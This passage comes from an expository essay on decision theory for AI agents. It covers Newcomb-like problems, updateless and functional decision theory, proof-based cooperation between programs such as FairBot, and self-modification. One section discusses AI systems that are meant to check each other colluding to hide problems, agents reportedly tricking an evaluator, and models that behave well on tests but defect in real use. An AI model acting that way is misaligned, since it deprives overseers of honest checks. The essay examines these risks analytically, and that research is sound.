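
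- Smoke: 0.206 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 207,000
- Refrain: 0.794 × 1,000,000 = 794,000

An evidential agent refrains from smoking, although this does not protect it from cancer. A causal agent smokes. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her own urge to smoke already has the evidence about her cancer risk, so she learns nothing more from her choice. An agent following this version of EDT smokes, but also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

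Soares and Fallenstein designed a case that this defence does not cover. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends a message asking for $100 million in only two cases: if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and the system will refuse. The message explains this procedure.

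An evidential system that gets the message pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and loses an average of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A system that always refuses loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

A causal system would refuse here, but the researcher can exploit it in another way. She threatens to release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million, and she releases it only if she is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is released, paying is cheaper than refusing, so the causal system pays. If the system were going to refuse, she would not have released the virus.

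An agent that foresaw this threat could rewrite itself to refuse. A causal agent would do so if the researcher had not yet seen its code, because the rewrite would change her prediction. But if she stole the original code yesterday, the agent reasons that nothing it does today can affect what her copy does. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since it expects to face the threat anyway and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. They therefore did not want designers to leave an agent to correct its own decision theory.

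### Deciding as if the facts were still unknown

In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

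Causal and evidential agents both refuse, because they already know that the coin landed heads and paying would only lose them $10. An updateless agent uses the probabilities from before the toss:

- Pay on heads: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45
- Refuse on heads: 0

So it pays, even though it knows it won't get the $100.

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent example about keeping a secret. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability is always 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides the low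 card as well.

UDT comes in two versions. Let o be an observation, a an action and u the agent's utility. A policy π lists an action for every observation, and π* is the policy the agent actually follows. E stands for an average that uses the agent's beliefs from before it observed anything. Demski and colleagues write the two versions like this:

$$\text{UDT 1.0:}\quad \pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a E[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a]$$

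$$\text{UDT 1.1:}\quad \pi^* = \arg\max_\pi E[u \mid \pi^* = \pi]$$

UDT 1.0 chooses the best action for the current observation, while UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once. The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing for choosing one of each.

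In either round, a UDT 1.0 agent must estimate the probability p that it chooses green in the other round. Green is then worth 10p and red is worth 5(1 − p), so red is worth more if p is below one third. An agent that expects itself to choose red therefore has a reason to choose red, and can end up with $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the policies directly and chooses green twice. If nobody told the agent which round it was in, both rounds would look the same, and UDT 1.0 would choose green too.

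However, choosing a whole policy at once is rarely practical. An agent with ten on-off sensors and two possible actions has 1,024 possible observations and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies. Both versions also assume that the agent's original beliefs covered every situation it might face. Demski and Garrabrant object that a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

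### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the lesion problem. In their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result, given that anything else computing the same function must give the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relationship subjunctive dependence. They compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other.

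In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent reasons that the million is probably there if it takes one box and probably missing if it takes both. This gives the same expected values as EDT, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's choice, so an FDT agent assumes that smoking doesn't change its risk of cancer, and it smokes.

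Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by asking what a causal agent would commit to in advance. Before the prediction, it would commit to taking one box, because this would make the million more likely, but it would not commit to avoiding smoking, because this would not make cancer less likely.

FDT agents also pay in counterfactual mugging, because Omega's prediction depends on the agent's decision function, and an FDT agent considers how that function's output affects the outcome under both heads and tails.

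| Theory | What the agent compares | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What each action would cause | Both boxes | Refuses |
| Evidential | What to expect given each action | One box | Refuses |
| Updateless | How good each action or policy looked in advance | One box | Pays |
| Functional | What would follow from each output of the decision function | One box | Pays |

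### What else would change if the program chose differently

FDT and UDT both need a way to work out what would happen if a program gave an output that it does not actually give. Soares and Fallenstein call such claims logical counterfactuals. One approach is to extend the causal diagram by adding a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on it. But this requires finding the algorithm in a description of the world that may be written only in terms of molecules, and drawing the right arrows to imperfect copies, such as an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein did not know how to do this in general.

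Their other approach replaces the diagram with a search for proofs:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the policies one by one.
3. If Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent follows this policy, this outcome happens", choose that policy.
4. If no policy has such a proof, try the next-best outcome.

If the researcher has already stolen the agent's code, the agent could lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million. There is no proof that paying leads to no loss, because the researcher will make her threat if the agent is going to pay. The agent refuses because refusing provably leads to no loss. Her copy of the agent would refuse too, so she would never make the threat.

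The method also avoids the five-and-ten mistake. The agent begins with the outcome of getting $10 and finds the simple proof that taking the 10 leads to it. It could prove the false statement "if I take the 5, I get 10" only by proving that it won't take the 5. But it would then take the 5, contradicting what it had proved.

This protection works only when the algorithm is analysing itself. Suppose the outputs "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the algorithm to find the best output for a program that always outputs "low". Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "medium", so the statement "if the program outputs medium, the result is 3" counts as true. The algorithm may then recommend "medium", even though "high" is better.

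The method can also turn the ability to predict others into a disadvantage. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows that the AI can predict her, so she writes 9. The AI predicts this and writes 1, since anything higher would get it nothing. The human gets $9 and the AI gets only $1 because the AI can predict her choice.

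In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. In ordinary mathematics, a falsehood implies everything. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then "FDT recommends both boxes" would imply both that box B is empty and that it is full. Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper.

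Yudkowsky and Soares called this gap an open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Ben Levinstein and Soares, likewise accepts that a complete version of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar. It defends FDT with a case that CDT handles badly. Death predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits in that city. As soon as a CDT agent settles on one city, the other looks safer, so it can't make a stable choice. An FDT agent expects to meet Death in either city, so it stays where it is and saves the cost of the journey. The example gives a reason to want a theory like FDT, but it doesn't supply the missing account of counterfactuals.

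### Which programs count as the same

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different algorithms if it means the same as ours. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the physical machines determines which description is right, or whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. Without an account of what makes two physical processes run the same algorithm, FDT is in his view "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

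Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. An FDT agent would presumably treat this as a mere correlation, like the lesion, and take both boxes. But MacAskill thinks the usual reasons for taking one box don't depend on how the predictor makes her predictions. He adds that cases range gradually from a lesion to a predictor, so at some point a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

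Demski replied that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term for MIRI's decision theories, so some of its vagueness was deliberate. He also argued that other theories have trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. The five-and-ten problem supports his second point, but it doesn't give a designer a way to determine whether two particular programs count as the same.

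### Judging a choice before or after the news

MacAskill's best-known example concerns an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The agent can see a bomb in the left box, and taking that box means burning to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note in which she wrote that she had predicted "right". The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

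According to MacAskill, FDT recommends the left box because if the agent's function output "left", the simulation would probably have output "left" too, and there would have been no bomb. He thinks this advice is plainly wrong, because an agent who is certain of each action's outcome should choose the action with the better outcome.

Demski defends the advice by evaluating it from the agent's position before the prediction is made. An agent disposed to take the left box has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying, while an agent disposed to take the right box always loses $100. Being disposed to take the left box is better unless avoiding death is worth more than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶. He argues that a decision problem should describe how agents come to face it, and that a policy should be judged by how well it does across that whole process. Another commenter noted that the case doesn't specify what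 the simulated agent sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, an agent who does see one can take the right box without changing the prediction, and the conflict disappears.

In Schwarz's simpler version, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face blackmail again. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands. Schwarz considers this advice "insane" because the person can no longer avoid the demand. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

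Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. They receive fewer blackmail demands, but do worse than causal agents once they receive one. In another example, a man values being alive but knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father used FDT to make the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them and being miserable. A commenter replied that some of these situations are impossible if the predictions are always right. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who sometimes make mistakes, so an FDT agent could still face these situations.

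A designer can test average success, but only after choosing which problems the agents will face. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulates competition between the theories and argues that FDT's potential advantage is robust. Schwarz would reply that the result depends on the environment. If someone gave bad choices to FDT agents and good ones to agents that use causal decision theory, a sensible designer would avoid FDT.

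Both critics suggest ways to get some of FDT's benefits without adopting it. Schwarz would change what a causal agent cares about. If it cares about its copy's payoff as much as its own, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is worth more to it than defecting, whatever the copy does. MacAskill would apply CDT to characters as well as actions, so defecting could be the right act even if being a cooperative person is better.

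This may be enough for people, but the designer of an AI system still has to decide what sort of agent to build. A cooperative agent will sometimes take actions that are wrong according to MacAskill's theory, while an agent that always takes the right action by CDT can be exploited by a researcher with its source code. UDT and FDT are most convincing as answers to the designer's question, when the designer knows which predictions others will make. Someone who already faces the bomb is asking a different question, and the designer's reasons for preferring a policy don't show that this person should choose to burn.

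### Language models and Newcomb's problem

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions for testing how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test ability and have agreed answers, while others ask which view a model favours where decision theorists disagree. The models tested varied widely in their views, and the more capable ones tended to favour evidential reasoning. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

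*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) uses Newcomb-like questions to measure how similar two models are. One attitude question asks whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. One ability question asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The similarity score is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time, so a score of 40% would be weak evidence of similarity.

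The study reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. Causal and evidential agents disagree about whether to cooperate in this situation, but a model could cooperate for reasons other than evidential reasoning, such as having learned from human writing that cooperation is good. Matching answers also don't show that two models reason in the same way, so the score doesn't settle MacAskill's question about identical algorithms.

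*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (February 2026) treats a tendency to take one box as a trait that researchers might strengthen or weaken by changing a model's internal activity. It defines the trait with two opposite instructions, one to answer as someone who trusts the predictor and wants the best long-term result, and the other to answer as someone who doubts the predictor and prefers an immediate, guaranteed reward.

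These instructions confuse causal reasoning with doubt about the predictor and impatience. A causal decision theorist can trust the predictor completely and still take both boxes, because the prediction is already made. A model that follows the second instruction may take both boxes out of doubt or impatience, without reasoning causally. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the predictor's accuracy and see when the model's choice changes. With the usual amounts, a consistent evidential agent would switch at 50.05% accuracy, and a consistent causal agent would never switch.

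## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself has a reason to cooperate, but programs by different designers are rarely exact copies. Suppose two designers each submit a program. Each program receives the other's source code, and they play once. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The designers want programs that can cooperate with each other but are unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

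Computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can be stable when programs read each other's code. He defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither designer could get a higher payoff by replacing only their own. His example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program each get a payoff of 2. A designer who switches to any other program will face a defector and get at most 1.

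In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and object that it is too fragile. If someone translates one copy into another programming language, the two copies defect against each other. A designer could add a list of approved opponents, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. If the two programs try to simulate each other instead, neither finishes.

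### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues' alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and otherwise defects. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this outcome is harder to predict. Each one's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, which suggests that both will fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to predict the outcome in a version of this problem. All of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

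1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true. PA can prove this by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

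Löb's theorem, which prevents an agent that relies on proofs from approving its own successor, makes cooperation possible here. The argument depends only on what each program does when it finds a proof, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common. The argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof.

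### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 where it could have got 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the 3. It cooperates only if it finds both of these proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For this search PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

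CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. FairBot passes, but only because the test uses the stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that this search fails. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PA would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The stronger system can prove that the search fails because it has PA's consistency as an extra axiom. Once FairBot has passed this test, PrudentBot only needs a proof that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot applies the same test to PrudentBot, and Löb's theorem leads both to cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

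The table shows the payoff to the program on the left when it plays the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program in the table against each of these four opponents, but another program can do better against a different opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against it and PrudentBot gets 1. Since an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code, no program gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent.

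Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing FairBot's generosity to CooperateBot as a virtue. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital but almost certainly won't, so it corresponds to CooperateBot. Nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus. Someone who cared about the virus's welfare would have different payoffs, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

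### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot, as Barasz and colleagues define them, search through infinitely many proofs, so no computer could run them. Critch gave FairBot a limit of k characters per proof and proved a version of Löb's theorem that still applies. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n characters. For any function f that grows fast enough:

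$$\text{if PA proves } \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big), \text{ then for some } \hat{k} \text{ PA proves } \forall k > \hat{k},\ p(k)$$

For two FairBots with limit k, let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate, and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. The theorem then gives one general proof that they cooperate whenever k is above some threshold. Turning this into a proof for a particular k mainly requires adding the number k itself, and even 10¹⁰⁰ has only 101 digits, so for large k the proof fits easily within the limit. If k is too small for a proof that they cooperate, both programs defect.

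Critch proved the same for any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the opponent cooperates, as long as they search far enough relative to the length of the opponent's code. He also thinks this challenges causal decision theory, which would advise each of two FairBots in separate rooms to defect. But a FairBot cannot defect while the other cooperates, because the other cooperates only after proving that the first will cooperate.

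Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, collected similar programs and worked out how they behave when k is large:

- CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other.
- CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It cooperates with its copy and with FairBot.
- DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects against its copy and against CUPOD.

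Two CUPODs defect against each other, because Löb's theorem lets each prove that the other will defect. This happens even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot, since it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, and so never defects against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues apply this result to organisations that open their rules and records to each other. Two companies that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal may stop once they can see each other's rules and records. Critch and colleagues suggest that, before becoming transparent, such companies adopt FairBot's policy of cooperating once they know the other side will.

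Searching every possible text for a proof takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBots can search in any order, so two that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They leave open whether an ordinary computer could find the proof with a more general search.

### A fixed proof system

Critch and colleagues assumed a proof system with certain properties, without specifying a particular system. For example, they assumed that the system can check any of its own proofs with another proof at most a fixed number of times as long. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) define a specific system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and prove the properties they need. They prove a weaker limit on the length of the checking proof, a polynomial of degree 16 instead of a fixed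 multiple, which is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. They checked their results in Lean, a proof assistant, with about 159,000 lines of code, most of which Anthropic's Claude models wrote.

They also determine what happens in their system when FairBot plays CUPOD with the same limit k. CUPOD's code is FairBot's code with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Critch and colleagues had considered an argument from this symmetry, but it failed because their proof checker did not treat the two actions alike. In the new system, the axioms make one action the number 0 and the other the number 1 without specifying which is which.

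1. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof therefore gives an equally long proof of the swapped statement.
2. FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the actions and the programs gives "FairBot defects", which is what CUPOD tries to prove.
3. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If they succeed, FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. If they fail, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.
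4. FairBot is unexploitable, so the searches must fail. FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct Critch and colleagues' expectation that DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot. As in the five-and-ten problem, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore leads to a proof of this statement, which makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, it defects against every opponent once k is large enough.

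PrudentBot's results are less secure. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs with suitable limits on their proof searches. Duclaux and colleagues study a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both of its searches. To cooperate with FairBot, it needs a proof of at most k characters that FairBot's search, also limited to k, fails against DefectBot. Whether a proof that short exists is tied to an unsolved problem about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no short contradictions. If the proof exists, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself. Otherwise, it defects against both, and the payoffs for those matchups in the table would fall from 2 to 1.

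### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation between AI systems can be bad for people. Some safety methods have one AI system check another, and the checks fail if both systems agree to hide problems. If each system is tempted to report the other, but both would rather neither report than both report, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding to hide problems.

Duclaux and colleagues asked how much two programs need to know about each other to cooperate. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a library of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CUPOD. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. When the programs could read each other's code, mutual defection was still one possible equilibrium, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation.

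They then replaced the code with partial information. Each program received a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, and cooperated if the probability of a suitable opponent reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, full cooperation became possible once information about behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent, or once information about the structure of the code removed 7%. At a threshold of 0.8, with information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when 47% of the uncertainty was removed, but every simulated population reached full cooperation when 48% was removed. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

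Designers who want AI systems to check each other may therefore need to limit what the systems can learn about each other. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how the unsettled proof-length problem is resolved. If the proofs fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, but they tested no language models themselves.

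### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write such programs. For the reading test, they took 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, was right 87.6% of the time. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, o4-mini was still right 84.2% of the time, so it was not relying only on labels such as "tit for tat". Several weaker models scored below 50% when they answered directly but above 70% when they reasoned step by step first.

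For the writing test, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other:

1. Each copy received one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or use deception where it helped.
2. It described a strategy in words and then wrote it as a program.
3. The two programs received each other's code and played a 10-round game, either the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid.
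4. Each copy saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program. This continued for 10 stages, and the researchers repeated the experiment 10 times.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The copies instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, the copies that simply maximised their payoff took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative copies was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

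These results are weak evidence for FairBot's kind of cooperation. In a repeated game, a program can punish defection in the next round, so tit for tat works without reading any code. Tit for tat is also common in the models' training data. None of the programs relied on formal proofs, and the models are now old. A more direct test would have current models write programs for a single-round game, where a program cannot punish defection.

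### From source code to neural networks

FairBot needs an opponent whose behaviour it can deduce from the code in a proof of manageable length. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and having a copy of them doesn't give anyone a practical way to prove that the model will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues considered perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and did not conclude that intelligent agents would cooperate in practice.

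One way around this is for a model to write a short program that acts in its place, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. Others can read the program and perhaps prove things about it. But any such proof covers only the program, so the model must have no other way to act in the game.

Another approach is to rely on partial evidence about the model itself, from tests or from studying its internal workings. Duclaux and colleagues prove a limit on this approach. If each player can always change its action without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither side chooses its program at random are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A model that behaves well on test questions but can distinguish them from real use is in this position, because it can defect in real use without changing its test results.

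## Trusting a successor without proof

An agent that can't prove that its successor is reliable may still judge that it is probably good enough, or test it. In both cases, the agent gives up certainty and drops the demand for proof that leads to the Löbian obstacle.

### What changes with probabilities

Demski and colleagues start from an observation Stuart Armstrong made in 2013. He considered an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. A version of Löb's theorem for this agent might be that if it can prove "if I give A a probability of at least 0.99, then A is true", then it can prove A. Armstrong's counterexample takes A to be 0 = 1.

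1. The agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it knows that it gives "0 = 1 is false" a probability extremely close to 1.
2. It also knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. So it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.99.
3. Since the first half is false, the agent can prove "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.99, then 0 = 1".
4. If this version of Löb's theorem held, the agent could now prove 0 = 1.

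A consistent agent can't prove 0 = 1, so the theorem does not carry over. Peano arithmetic fails at step 2 because it cannot prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

This removes an obstacle to trusting a successor but gives no reason to trust it. The dam program could avoid Löb's theorem and still think its successor has a 50% chance of flooding the valley. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the 2012 workshop result on probabilities that refer to themselves, warned that the Löbian obstacle remained. Researchers still needed a version of the theory that a computer could use, and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. Logical induction later gave programs a way to learn to trust their own future beliefs, but it doesn't choose actions. Probabilistic agents can also trust too much, like the ones that all leave the button for another agent to press.

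### Trust as having no wish to modify

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. For example, an agent that uses causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem would like to make its later self take only one box, so it doesn't trust that later self. The definition also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI system.

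Their first result concerns UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once. Some actions modify the agent by fixing what it will do in a later situation. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For instance, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also pretend to use the iron. The effective policy eff(π) replaces each self-modification in a policy π with its counterpart and writes the forced responses directly into the policy. It behaves exactly like π but contains no self-modification.

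The theorem needs an assumption that the world is fair, meaning that how well a policy does depends only on its behaviour:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{eff}(\pi_1) = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_2), \text{ then } E[u \mid \pi^* = \pi_1] = E[u \mid \pi^* = \pi_2]$$

It would be fair to punish an agent for walking east, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++. Without some assumption of this kind, the world could simply punish every agent that leaves itself alone. The proof then takes two lines:

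1. Any self-modifying policy π behaves like eff(π), so by fairness the two have the same expected utility.
2. So for every self-modifying policy there is one without self-modification that is just as good, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision. It settles its response to every situation in advance, so it has no later decisions to trust. The Vingean principle requires trust in a successor whose choices the agent cannot predict.

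UDT 1.0 is closer to this, because it chooses one action at a time and may not know what it will do elsewhere. But it can coordinate badly with itself, as in the game with the red and green buttons, and then it has a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. The second theorem rules these cases out by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action on its own. The effective version of the agent's own policy is equally good overall, so that version's actions must look at least as good as any self-modification the agent was about to make.

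Demski and colleagues say the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

### Reasoning about one's own decision rule

The third theorem requires more of the agent. Suppose the dam program uses UDT 1.0 to choose today's gate settings. It could also rewrite itself to open the gates halfway if a storm warning arrives tomorrow.

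1. By a finer version of the fairness assumption, the rewrite is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the program were going to open the gates halfway tomorrow anyway.
2. This can't be better than the best possible pair of an action today and a response tomorrow.
3. The program assumes that "tomorrow I will give the response from the best pair" is worth at least as much as the best pair, though it doesn't know which response that is.
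4. It assumes that the best response, judged separately tomorrow, will be the one from the best pair.
5. It knows that it will use UDT 1.0 tomorrow, so it already expects to choose that response. Leaving its code alone is therefore at least as good as the rewrite.

The program relies on knowing its own decision rule, as the Vingean principle requires, and never predicts what it will do tomorrow.

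The third step is the weakest. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also covers only self-modifications that change a single response and don't force further self-modifications. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this limit but not to remove it for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

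All the probabilities in these theorems are the agent's own, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy every assumption and still be wrong to trust itself.

Demski and colleagues would like to replace these beliefs with something like a logical inductor's, but UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They illustrate what they want with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega asks what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay the $10 only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They want an agent that likewise uses the results of its own calculations unless it has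 a good reason not to, but they offer only conjectures about how to build one.

### Which agents keep their goals

None of the three theorems rules out a tie, so an agent that is indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone might do either. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) wanted a stronger guarantee. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it. Hibbard had proved that at least one best policy leaves the agent unmodified, and Everitt and colleagues looked for conditions under which every best policy does so in all important respects.

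In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. Typing a certain command instead of a move replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1.

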